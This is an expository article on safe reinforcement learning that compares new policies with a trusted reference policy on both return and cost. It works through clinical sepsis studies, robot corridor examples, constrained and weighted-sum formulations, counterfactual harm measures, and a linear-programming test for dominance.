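# Using a safe reference policy as a baseline: choosing actions that improve on it in both performance and safety

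## What a safe reference policy is and how it is measured

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions, and a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A safe reference policy is one that people already trust, such as a hospital's usual practice, a turbine's conventional controller, or a model that has been in service for a year. Engineers judge a new policy against it, and the new policy should earn at least as much reward and do no more harm. Papers also call the reference the baseline, behaviour, backup or mentor policy, depending on its role.

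A recent example comes from intensive care for septic shock, in which an infection drives blood pressure dangerously low. Doctors first give norepinephrine to raise it and may add a second drug, vasopressin, but randomised trials give them little guidance on when. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a rule for this decision on the records of 3,608 patients and compared it with what clinicians had done for other patients. Every hour, for up to 120 hours, the rule chooses between starting vasopressin and waiting. Among 10,217 patients in three outside datasets, it would have started the drug for 87%, whereas the clinicians started it for 31%. The reward used to score these decisions combined deaths in hospital with serum lactate, blood pressure, organ failure and norepinephrine dose. The researchers estimated that the rule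 earned a higher reward than the clinicians did, both overall (a difference of 31, 95% confidence interval 15 to 52) and on each of the five components.

The researchers made the comparison using old records and treated nobody by the rule. Among 628 patients held back from the California hospitals that supplied the training data, the interval ran from −48 to 129, so the rule may not have been better there. The results also lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour steps or weighted the components equally. *ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) adds that a fairly weak unrecorded influence could explain the lower mortality, and the records left out the choice of antibiotics, among other things.

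Between 28% and 43% of the patients in the outside datasets died in hospital, so clinicians' practice is far from harmless here, but it is still a useful standard. Hospitals already know and accept these results, so a new rule that truly does no worse adds no danger. With this reference, the designer also doesn't have to specify a tolerable amount of harm in advance. A constrained Markov decision process does require this, because it maximises return under a fixed ceiling on cost. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021), which tests its method on sepsis records, describes this requirement as the main limitation of that approach.

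A reference policy in daily use also produces data. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses importance weighting to estimate the risk of an untested policy from the records of a safe one. Each record is weighted by the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action, divided by the safe policy's probability of taking it. If the safe policy chose an action 20% of the time and the new policy would choose it 60% of the time, each record of that action counts three times.

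The reference policy also remains available when learning fails. The algorithm in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) can return the known safe policy instead of a new candidate. This never counts as a failure, because the paper defines failure as returning a policy that performs worse than the safe one.

### Return, cost and advantage

A state $s$ is the information on which a policy acts, for instance a patient's vital signs and laboratory values in a given hour. An action $a$ is one of the available choices, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ chooses $a$ in state $s$. Each action is followed by a reward $R(s,a)$, which scores performance, a cost $C(s,a)$, which scores harm, and a new state. The standard model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the new state depends only on the current state and action. Real records often fit this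 assumption poorly. The vasopressin rule used 14 hourly measurements, and Murray and colleagues warn that two patients with different histories can look identical on those measurements.

A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. Kalimouttou and colleagues set $\gamma$ at 0.99. With hourly steps, a reward one day ahead counts for 79% of an immediate one, and a reward five days ahead for 30%. At 0.95, which they also tried, these figures fall to 29% and 0.2%, so a death on the fifth day counts for almost nothing. The link between following the rule and surviving was weaker at 0.95. The odds ratio for death was 0.91, compared with 0.81 at 0.99, and its interval included no effect.

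The return of a policy is its expected total of discounted rewards, and its cost is the same sum over harms:

$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that may happen while $\pi$ chooses the actions. Higher is better for $J_R$ and lower is better for $J_C$.

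Both numbers describe a policy from the start of the process. To judge it partway through, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use value functions, and they give cost a set of its own. The value $V_R^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onwards under $\pi$. The action-value $Q_R^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the first action is $a$ and $\pi$ chooses all the later ones. Their difference is the advantage:

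$$A_R^\pi(s,a)=Q_R^\pi(s,a)-V_R^\pi(s),\qquad A_C^\pi(s,a)=Q_C^\pi(s,a)-V_C^\pi(s).$$

Suppose that from some state, following the reference policy $\pi_0$ gives an expected reward of 10 and an expected cost of 0.3, while taking action $a$ once and then returning to $\pi_0$ gives 12 and 0.5. The reward advantage of $a$ is 2 and its cost advantage is 0.2, so $a$ improves performance but is less safe than following $\pi_0$.

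Advantages add up to a comparison of whole policies. For any policy $\pi$,

$$J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_0)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_R^{\pi_0}(s,a)\big],$$

and the same identity holds with $C$ in place of $R$. The symbol $d^\pi$ stands for the discounted frequency with which $\pi$ visits each state. That is the awkward part in practice, because records of the reference show the states that $\pi_0$ visits, and a new policy may lead somewhere else.

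Murray and colleagues show what can go wrong with subtracting harm from reward to get a single score, as the vasopressin study did. A death scored −20 and a reduction in norepinephrine +1, but reductions can recur hour after hour and together outweigh the penalty. With $\gamma=0.99$, a death at the 120th hour counts for only about −6 at the start, so seven early reductions would outweigh it. Separate value functions for return and cost make such a trade visible.

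### Doing better on both counts

A policy $\pi$ is at least as good as the reference on both measures when

$$J_R(\pi)\ge J_R(\pi_0)\quad\text{and}\quad J_C(\pi)\le J_C(\pi_0).$$

The reference itself passes this test. To dominate the reference, a policy must satisfy both inequalities, at least one of them strictly. It is strictly better on both measures when both inequalities are strict. For example, a hypothetical warehouse robot could have the number of deliveries as its return and the number of collisions as its cost.

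| Policy | Expected deliveries per shift | Expected collisions per 1,000 shifts | Against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40 | 2 | – |
| A | 44 | 2 | dominates |
| B | 44 | 1 | dominates, strictly better on both |
| C | 55 | 9 | better return, worse cost |
| D | 25 | 0.5 | worse return, better cost |

These are averages over all starting points. A policy could beat the reference on average and still do worse from a few rare states, so some authors require the inequality to hold in every state.

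Nobody outside a simulator knows the true figures, so methods that learn from data promise something weaker. Satija and colleagues allow a tolerance $\zeta$ and a probability of error $\delta$. For one reward and one cost, their condition on a data set $\mathcal{D}$ becomes

$$\Pr\big(J_R(\pi)>J_R(\pi_0)-\zeta\ \text{ and }\ J_C(\pi)<J_C(\pi_0)+\zeta\ \big|\ \mathcal{D}\big)>1-\delta.$$

A policy can meet this condition while being slightly worse than the reference on both measures, so meeting it does not establish dominance. The condition also requires both comparisons to hold together, and two separate tests, each right with probability 95%, guarantee only a 90% probability that both are right. Because the same $\zeta$ applies to both measures, their scales matter. For the robot, losing one delivery per shift is a small loss, but one extra collision per 1,000 shifts is a 50% increase over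 the reference.

The tolerance can be too wide to be useful. For a single reward, *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues) shows that the new policy's value is at most $\varepsilon G_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ below the reference's in every state, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\varepsilon$ limits the departure from the reference, and $G_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. With $\gamma=0.99$, setting $\varepsilon=0.01$ already permits a loss as large as $G_{\max}$.

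Whether a policy dominates is a fact about the policy and its environment, but *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) treats "this policy is safe" as a statement of belief given the data, so more data can change the judgment even if the policy stays the same. The paper calls an algorithm safe if the probability that it proposes a policy below the required performance is at most $\delta$.

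### Two meanings of "safe"

That last definition covers only performance, not harm. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field as covering problems where reasonable performance matters, or respect for safety constraints, or both. Using "safe" for both causes much confusion.

In the literature on safe policy improvement, "safe" means earning at least as much return as a baseline. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, call a policy safe if its expected return stays above a bound with high probability. The bound can be the return of the initial policy. This usage reflects a statistical concern that a policy learned from limited data may look better than the one in use but perform worse.

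Other papers use "safe" to mean rarely causing harm, though some are stricter than others. Prinster and colleagues keep the average loss below a tolerance the user chooses, so some violations can occur. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) excludes unsafe states from the learning process entirely, rather than allowing them with a small probability.

The warehouse robot example shows how the two meanings differ. Policy C makes more deliveries than the reference, so it is safe in the first sense, even though it collides more than four times as often. Policy D has a quarter of the reference's collisions, so it is safe in the second sense under any ceiling the reference meets, but it fails the first test because it makes 25 deliveries against the reference's 40. Adding a collision penalty to the reward helps only if the penalty is large enough. C makes 15 more deliveries per shift than the reference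 with 0.007 more collisions, so it still passes the first test unless the penalty for one collision exceeds the reward for about 2,100 deliveries.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends its harm rate to measure harm at each step relative to a chosen reference policy, and searches for a policy that is safer than that reference. This is close to the cost condition for dominance, but return must still be checked separately.

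### Where references come from and what a method must know

Human practice is the hardest reference policy to specify. The clinicians' 31% is an average over datasets in which they started vasopressin for 20%, 24% and nearly half of the patients, so possibly no single doctor follows the policy used as the standard. Doctors also don't record how likely they were to choose each treatment. Analysts who need those probabilities for importance weighting must estimate them from the records, and any error carries over into the weights. Several methods of safe policy improvement initially assumed that the probabilities were known. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) uses estimates instead, and Satija and colleagues report that guarantees of this kind can still hold with estimated probabilities.

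A conventional controller, such as those that run gas turbines in the setting Scholl and colleagues describe, has the opposite problem. Its program fixes the action in every state, so its action probabilities are known exactly. But this also means the data contain no record of other actions in those states, and reweighting the data cannot create one.

An earlier trained model usually gives exact action probabilities and some variety in its actions. Prinster and colleagues use either a previously deployed model or one trained on actions known to be safe as the reference. Their method limits the ratio between the new policy's action probabilities and the reference's, so it must be able to compute both. It also relies on the reference already meeting the user's risk tolerance. *SafeAdapt* (2026) also starts from a trained policy, which it adapts to maximise return in an environment with different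 dynamics. The adapted policy must provably stay safe on the original task, so the method needs labels for unsafe actions on that task.

Some reference policies serve only as backups. In *RECREG* (2026), a backup policy trained for safety takes over when the task policy proposes an action that would leave the region from which the backup can still keep risk within the limit. The method requires knowing this region, which must include every starting state, but the backup's return hardly matters. The backup need not be the safest policy possible, though a less safe one has a smaller region and interrupts the task policy more often than necessary.

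A teacher may provide only samples of behaviour. García and Fernández (2019), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine a teacher's advice with the reuse of an existing policy. In their earlier *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, they started from robust but suboptimal behaviour and improved it on tasks including car parking and helicopter hovering. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* assumes that the behaviour policy never leaves the safe set, instead of measuring a cost. This is a strong assumption, and the safety argument fails if the policy sometimes does leave the set.

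Testing for dominance also requires a record of harm. The reward in the vasopressin study did not separately measure the drug's side effects, although the rule would give it to nearly three times as many patients as the clinicians did. Deaths and organ failure would reflect the most serious side effects, but the reward's five components cannot show whether the rule was as safe as the clinicians with respect to the others.

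## Keeping within a safety limit compared with improving on both return and safety

The usual way to build safety into a learning system is to pose its task as a constrained Markov decision process, which *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,$$

where $d$ is the safety limit. The reference policy does not appear in it. If the reference's cost is well below $d$, a learner can use up the margin to gain return, and the new policy may do more harm than the old one while meeting every requirement. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ask for more than this. They want every policy along the way to stay within the limit too, with a chosen level of confidence. Even so, any of those policies may be more harmful than the one the learner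 started from.

A designer can bring the reference $\pi_0$ into the problem in several ways.

| Problem | Aim | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | maximise $J_R(\pi)$ | $J_C(\pi)\le d$ |
| Reference's cost as the limit | maximise $J_R(\pi)$ | $J_C(\pi)\le J_C(\pi_0)$ |
| Reference's return as the floor | minimise $J_C(\pi)$ | $J_R(\pi)\ge J_R(\pi_0)$ |
| Weighted sum, no worse on either measure | maximise $J_R(\pi)-wJ_C(\pi)$ | $J_R(\pi)\ge J_R(\pi_0)$ and $J_C(\pi)\le J_C(\pi_0)$ |

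The weight $w$ is how much return the user would give up to avoid one unit of cost. Satija and colleagues state the weighted problem for any number of measures, and their MO-SPIBB algorithm solves it from recorded data.

When the conditions are defined relative to $\pi_0$, the reference meets them. An exact solution is therefore at least as good as the reference on both measures, and it dominates the reference if any policy in the environment can. This guarantee may not hold for a learner that stops before reaching the exact solution. One method in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the experts' average cost per episode as the limit. Each update raises return if the learner's average cost is within the limit, and lowers cost otherwise. This rule doesn't prevent return from falling below the experts' while cost comes down. The weighted problem includes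 both conditions explicitly, so a designer can check an unfinished policy against each.

### A robot in a corridor

An invented example shows how much the two approaches' answers can differ. A robot meets clear and crowded corridors equally often and chooses how to get through each one. Each pair below gives the return in points, followed by the expected number of collisions per 1,000 passages.

| Corridor | Slow | Fast | Detour |
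|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | (6, 1) | (10, 2) | – |
| Crowded | (6, 3) | (10, 13) | (5, 1) |

The reference policy always goes slowly. It earns 6 points in either corridor, and its cost is the average of 1 and 3, so it scores (6, 2). Suppose the designer sets the fixed limit at 5 and the weight $w$ at 1.

| Problem | Best policy | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 5 | fast when clear; when crowded, fast half the time and slow half the time | 9 | 5 |
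| Reference's cost as the limit | fast when clear; when crowded, slow half the time and detour half the time | 7.75 | 2 |
| Reference's return as the floor | when clear, fast a quarter of the time and otherwise slow; detour when crowded | 6 | 1.125 |
| Weighted sum, no worse on either measure | fast when clear, detour when crowded | 7.5 | 1.5 |

The fixed limit allows two and a half times the reference policy's safety cost, and the learned policy reaches that limit. The other three policies dominate the reference. Going fast when the way is clear and taking the detour when it is crowded is better than the reference on both measures and requires no random choices.

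A tighter limit would also have worked here. Any limit from 1.125 to 2 leads to a policy that dominates the reference. Below 1.125 the return falls under 6, and below 1 no policy qualifies. But the designer can find that range only by knowing the reference's cost and the alternatives' returns and costs. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024) warns that arbitrarily small limits can produce policies that fail at their task.

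Researchers often set limits relative to another policy. In one set of experiments, *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) trains an agent without constraints, measures its cost, and sets the limits at 25%, 50% and 75% of that cost. Meeting these limits shows that the algorithm can obey a range of constraints, but not that it improves on a trusted policy, because the limits are based on an agent that ignored safety.

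### Why a weighted sum protects neither measure

Designers often drop the conditions and maximise $J_R-wJ_C$ alone. In an appendix, Satija and colleagues consider what happens if the new policy has only to match the reference's weighted score. With one return and one cost, this requires

$$\big[J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_0)\big]-w\big[J_C(\pi)-J_C(\pi_0)\big]\ge 0.$$

A large enough improvement in either return or cost satisfies the inequality, even if the other gets worse. In the corridor with $w=0.3$, always going fast raises return by 4 and cost by 5.5. The weighted score rises by $4-0.3\times5.5=2.35$, although the robot collides almost four times as often.

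The effect of the weight is easy to trace in so small an example. The last column adds the two conditions back.

| Weight $w$ | Best policy for the weighted sum alone | Its return and cost | Return and cost with both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | always fast | (10, 7.5) | (7.75, 2) |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | fast when clear, slow when crowded | (8, 2.5) | (7.75, 2) |
| 0.5 to 4 | fast when clear, detour when crowded | (7.5, 1.5) | (7.5, 1.5) |
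| Above 4 | slow when clear, detour when crowded | (5.5, 1) | (6, 1.125) |

A weight between 0.5 and 4 happens to give a policy that improves on the reference in both return and safety. Lower weights make the policy less safe, and higher ones reduce its return. When improvement on both measures is required, a poor choice of weight can still make the improvement less useful, but it can't make the policy worse than the reference on either measure.

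Satija and colleagues saw the same pattern in the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They scored policies on survival and on the use of rare treatments, those that appeared fewer than ten times for a given patient state in the training data. The clinicians scored 64.8 for survival and 13.6 for rare treatments, where lower is better. A policy that put all the weight on survival reached an estimated 97.7, but its rare-treatment score roughly doubled to 27.6. Putting all the weight on avoiding rare treatments brought that score close to zero but lowered the survival score to 58.3. Equal weights did better than the clinicians on both, at 87.2 and 2.4, though the researchers say this case is rare and such weights are generally hard to find. All these figures are estimates from old records, and the rare-treatment score reflects possible risk rather than actual injuries.

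Many algorithms for the fixed-limit problem adjust the weight during training instead of asking the designer for it. They solve

$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}\big[J_R(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)\big],$$

where the weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, tends to rise while the policy's cost is above the limit and fall while it is below. This saves the designer from guessing. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a suitable weight depends on how the environment responds to actions, which the learner does not know at the start.

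Even the right weight may not keep the robot within the limit. With a limit of 2 in the corridor, the right weight is 0.5. At that weight, the policies scoring (7.5, 1.5) and (8, 2.5) both have a weighted score of 6.75, and so does every mixture of them, including the best permitted policy at (7.75, 2). A solver could therefore return any of them, including (8, 2.5), which breaks the limit.

*ReLOAD* (2023) uses the term "the scalarization fallacy" for the mistaken belief that the right weights solve the constrained problem. A constrained Markov decision process may need a random policy, whereas an ordinary one always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a small example in which the best constrained policy randomises with probability 2/3. According to *ReLOAD*, the problem mostly disappears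 when the limit is so tight or so loose that only one measure determines the best policy.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe a task in which no fixed rewards make the required policy the only best one. An agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base, where it cannot stay for two steps in a row. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability meets the requirement exactly. But if each place has a fixed reward, at least one best policy either stays in a single region or alternates between that region and the base, so it never visits the other region. The required policy is among the best only if all three places have the same reward, and then every policy is equally good.

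Their remedy is to keep adjusting the weights after training, while the agent operates. While the agent neglects a region, its weight grows until going there becomes worthwhile. They prove that the agent's behaviour meets the requirements in the long run and that its return is close to the best possible. However, the policy in use at any one moment may violate the requirements.

### Better on average, worse in some cases

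The policy that goes fast when the corridor is clear and takes the detour when it is crowded is better than the reference overall, but worse on one measure in each corridor. In the clear corridor its cost is 2, twice the reference's, and in the crowded one it earns 5 points instead of 6. If different people use the two corridors, the policy exposes people in the clear corridor to more collisions in exchange for fewer in the crowded one.

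The designer could require the new policy to be no worse than the reference in either corridor, but in this example only the reference itself meets that requirement. When the corridor is clear, any use of the fast option raises the cost above 1. When it is crowded, let $f$ be the probability of going fast and $q$ the probability of taking the detour. The return stays at 6 or more only if $q\le4f$, and the cost stays at 3 or less only if $q\ge5f$. Both conditions hold only when $f$ and $q$ are zero. The whole improvement therefore comes from offsetting losses in one corridor with gains in the other.

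Fixed limits have the same weakness, because they usually apply to expected cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its limit applies to the average, so individual runs can exceed it. In the corridor, the policy that meets the limit of 5 goes fast through a crowd on a quarter of all passages, with an expected 13 collisions per 1,000. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) raises the same objection to weighted sums and Lagrangian methods.

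In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) argue that expected cost does not show whether the current state is leading towards a violation. They replace it with a risk score between 0 and 1. Each state has an unsafety value, which is zero if the state meets every constraint and grows with the size of any violation. The score adds up the discounted values along the policy's path, giving less weight to whatever follows an earlier violation. If neither the policy nor the environment is random, the score is zero exactly when the path from the current state never violates a constraint.

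Their training method aims to raise return and lower this risk with each update. It computes a separate update direction for each aim. If the two conflict, it removes from each the part that works against the other, then combines what remains. The researchers prove that a small enough step improves both measures relative to the current policy. Repeating such steps from a trusted reference policy would therefore produce a policy with higher return and lower risk by this measure. The proof assumes exact gradients, but in practice a learner estimates them from samples. In an emergency-braking test, the method violated no constraint from any starting state the researchers evaluated, and its performance averaged 1.05% below the optimum.

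### Counterfactual harm

An average over one state can also hide harm to some people, because people in the same recorded condition may respond differently to a treatment. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of four hypothetical patients who receive either surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the eight decisions the patient would have done better on medication. Using surgery only at the first step lowers the total to 29 and reduces the share of harmful decisions to a quarter.

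Let $Y(a)$ be the outcome that a person would have after action $a$, with higher values better. The harm rate of $a$ compared with a reference action $a'$ in state $x$ is

$$\mathrm{HR}(x;a,a')=\Pr\big(Y(a)<Y(a')\mid x\big).$$

The harm rate is counterfactual, since nobody receives both actions at the same moment. A companion measure, the harm value, captures how much worse people's outcomes are, as well as how often they are worse. The learner maximises the outcome minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the harm rate.

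Policy-relative harm replaces the fixed action $a'$ with whatever the reference policy would have done:

$$\mathrm{HR}(x;\pi,\pi_0)=\mathrm{HR}\big(x;\pi(x),\pi_0(x)\big).$$

If doctors' practice is the reference, a policy's harm rate is the share of patients in state $x$ who would have had a better outcome under the doctor's choice than under the policy's. A policy that copies the doctor has a harm rate of zero. The definition compares outcomes at the current step only, so a treatment that makes a patient feel worse this month but better for the next year counts as harm.

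Two assumptions are necessary to estimate the harm rate. The records must include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and what followed. The analyst must also assume how a person's outcomes under the two actions are related, and no amount of data of this kind can reveal that. The paper models the relation with a copula, a function that joins two separate distributions into a joint one. In the Gaussian version,

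$$\mathrm{HR}(x;a,a')=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x,a')-r(x,a)}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_{a'}^2-2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, $r$ is the mean outcome, $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_{a'}$ are the standard deviations, and $\rho$ is the assumed correlation.

The choice of $\rho$ can greatly change the estimated share of people harmed. Suppose the new action is better by 1 point on average and outcomes under each action have a standard deviation of 1. With $\rho=0$, the new action harms 24% of people, and with $\rho=0.5$, it harms 16%. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the share approaches zero because everyone gains nearly the same amount. The same records are compatible with all three results, so the paper sensibly recommends reporting results for a range of correlations.

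Its main application uses 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each followed monthly for 60 months, and four groups of drug combinations. The treatments in the data had an estimated outcome of 3.345 and a harm rate of 0.383. A policy trained on outcomes alone did better on both, at 6.063 and 0.268. Adding the harm penalty reduced the harm rate further, to between 0.065 and 0.130 depending on $\beta$ and $\rho$, but also lowered the outcome to between 4.901 and 5.701. These policies still did much better than the treatments in the data on both measures.

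The test has two weaknesses as evidence about a reference policy. It measures harm against one fixed group of drug combinations rather than the treatment each patient received, so it doesn't test harm relative to a policy. The paper also reports the same harm rates for the historical and outcome-only policies at all three correlations, although its formula implies that the rates should change with the correlation.

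A simulation in the supplement shows the weighted-sum problem again. The policy that generated the data had a return of 1.249 and an average harm of 0.133. With $\beta=0.1$, the learned policy improved on both, with a return of 2.264 and an average harm of 0.070. With $\beta=0.9$, harm fell to 0.043, but the return of 0.981 was lower than the original policy's, so a condition on return would have ruled this policy out.

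### When a fixed limit is the better standard

A fixed limit can set a safety standard that is independent of current practice. For example, a regulator may decide how many collisions are acceptable in a public building, and that number shouldn't depend on which robot the building owns. A comparison with a reference policy carries over the reference's flaws, whether it is too risky or too cautious.

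Suppose the trusted robot goes slowly when the corridor is clear and always takes the detour when it is crowded. Its return is 5.5 and its cost is 1, lower than that of any other policy. If it must do no more harm than this reference, it can never change its behaviour, even if the building's rules are less strict and allow a cost of 5, which would make a return of 9 possible.

A reference policy can also be too dangerous. The robot that always goes fast has a return of 10 and a cost of 7.5. Every safer policy has a lower return, so none can dominate it, and a designer who insists on dominance has to leave the robot as it is. A cost limit of 5 would require a safer policy, with a return of 9. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Policies* (2020) addresses this situation by using a baseline policy that need not satisfy the cost limit to speed up learning, while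 keeping the limit as a separate requirement.

Small increases in cost can also build up when each new policy becomes the next reference, whereas a fixed limit does not change with the reference. If every replacement may exceed its predecessor's cost by a tolerance $\zeta$, ten replacements can raise the cost by $10\zeta$ even though each one passes its comparison.

Some guarantees for learning by trial and error also depend on the margin between the limit and the reference's cost. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) defines a safe baseline as a policy whose expected cost is below the limit. It describes an earlier algorithm, OptPess-LP, that starts from such a baseline and never violates the limit while learning. The bound on the return this algorithm loses while learning is inversely proportional to the margin. In the corridor, where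 the reference's cost is 2, a limit of 5 leaves a margin of 3. Lowering the limit to 2 removes the margin and makes the bound infinite.

Where a sound outside standard exists, a designer can apply both tests by requiring

$$J_C(\pi)\le\min\{d,\;J_C(\pi_0)\}.$$

If the reference policy already meets the safety limit $d$, the new policy must be at least as safe as the reference, and the condition on return can stay in place. If the reference exceeds $d$, the new policy must meet $d$ instead, and the designer may have to accept less return than the reference earned.

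## When a policy better than the reference on both counts exists

Some reference policies cannot be improved on in both performance and safety. For instance, no policy dominates the robot's policy of always going fast. If the designer knows every transition probability, reward and cost, an exact test can determine whether a dominating policy exists. Limited data would make the designer less certain of the answer, but whether such a policy exists depends only on the environment and the reference.

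### The achievable pairs of return and cost

A policy's return and cost depend only on how often it takes each action in each state. Its occupancy measure lists these frequencies, with later steps discounted:

$$x^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The entries add up to 1, and return is linear in them:

$$J_R(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}x^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

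Cost has the same form with $C$ in place of $R$.

Only some lists of frequencies are possible, because a process has to start in a state or arrive there before it can act there. A non-negative $x$ is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when, for every state $s'$,

$$\sum_a x(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a).$$

Here $\mu(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. Dividing each entry by its state's total gives the policy, $\pi(a\mid s)=x(s,a)/\sum_{a'}x(s,a')$. In a state with a total of zero, any action works, and a cautious designer can copy the reference there. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, use the same construction for long-run averages, where the starting distribution drops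 out of the equation.

These conditions are linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Return and cost are also linear, so plotting one against the other projects the solid onto a convex polygon. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) proves this for finite discounted problems with any number of objectives, and shows that deterministic policies achieve every corner.

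Convexity here means that if you toss a coin at the start to choose between two policies and follow the chosen one throughout, the expected result lies halfway between theirs. The recovery formula then gives a single policy with the same expected result without the coin toss, though its action probabilities are usually not an even mix of the two policies' probabilities. Suppose the two policies differ in only one state, where the agent spends 30% of its time under the first and 10% under the second. To get the halfway result, the combined policy must take the first policy's action there with probability $0.15/(0.15+0.05)$, or 75%.

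In the corridor example, clear and crowded corridors each make up half of the passages whatever the robot does. It has six deterministic policies.

| When clear | When crowded | Return | Cost | Place in the polygon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | detour | 5.5 | 1 | corner, undominated |
| fast | detour | 7.5 | 1.5 | corner, undominated |
| fast | slow | 8 | 2.5 | corner, undominated |
| fast | fast | 10 | 7.5 | corner, undominated |
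| slow | fast | 8 | 7 | corner, dominated |
| slow | slow (the reference) | 6 | 2 | inside |

The lines joining the first four points in order form the Pareto front, the set of results that no policy dominates. The reference lies inside the polygon. Policies with the same return as the reference, 6, can have any cost from 1.125 to 2.2, and the reference's cost of 2 is near the top of that range.

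### A linear program for finding a dominating policy

Drawing the polygon becomes impractical very quickly. With 20 states and 5 actions there are about 95 trillion deterministic policies. A linear program avoids listing them, because it searches over occupancy measures directly. Let $u$ be the gain in return over the reference and $v$ the reduction in cost:

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{x,u,v\,\ge\,0}\quad & u+v\\ \text{subject to}\quad & J_R(x)\ge J_R(\pi_0)+u,\\ & J_C(x)\le J_C(\pi_0)-v,\\ & x\ \text{satisfies the flow equation in every state.}\end{aligned}$$

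For 20 states and 5 actions, the program has 102 variables and 22 constraints besides non-negativity. The reference's occupancy measure with $u=v=0$ satisfies them all, so the program always has a solution. A policy that dominates the reference exists exactly when the best total is positive, and the solution then gives that policy's occupancy measure.

The program picks fast when the corridor is clear and the detour when it is crowded, with $u=1.5$ and $v=0.5$. No policy dominates this one, because a dominating policy would have given a larger total. *The Multi-Objective Polynomial Optimization* (2021) describes the same property for a similar test in a broader class of problems. Multiplying $u$ or $v$ by a positive constant affects which dominating policy the program selects, but not whether it finds one.

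### A certificate that the reference is undominated

When the answer is no, the program can also supply a reason that others can check. Attach a weight $\alpha$ to the condition on return and $\beta$ to the condition on cost. By linear programming duality, the best total equals

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta\ge1}\ \max_{\pi}\ \Big\{\alpha\big[J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_0)\big]-\beta\big[J_C(\pi)-J_C(\pi_0)\big]\Big\}.$$

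The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must both be at least 1. If $\alpha$ were smaller, increasing $u$ would add more to the objective than it subtracted through the condition, so the inner maximum would be infinite. The same holds for $\beta$ and $v$.

Suppose no policy dominates the reference. The total is then zero, so some pair of positive weights makes the inner maximum zero, and no policy has a higher weighted score than the reference. Conversely, a dominating policy has a strictly higher score than the reference under every pair of positive weights, so the reference cannot be optimal for any of them. Dividing by $\alpha$ and writing $w=\beta/\alpha$ gives the certificate:

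$$\pi_0\ \text{is undominated}\iff \pi_0\ \text{maximises}\ J_R-wJ_C\ \text{for some}\ w>0.$$

van Rossum and Dollevoet (2025), in *Pareto-Optimal Linear Programming*, prove the equivalent result for linear problems with any number of measures. They use a hyperplane that has every achievable point on one side and every point that would improve on the given one on the other. They describe it as the counterpart of a classic theorem in welfare economics, under which any efficient allocation maximises some weighted sum of people's utilities.

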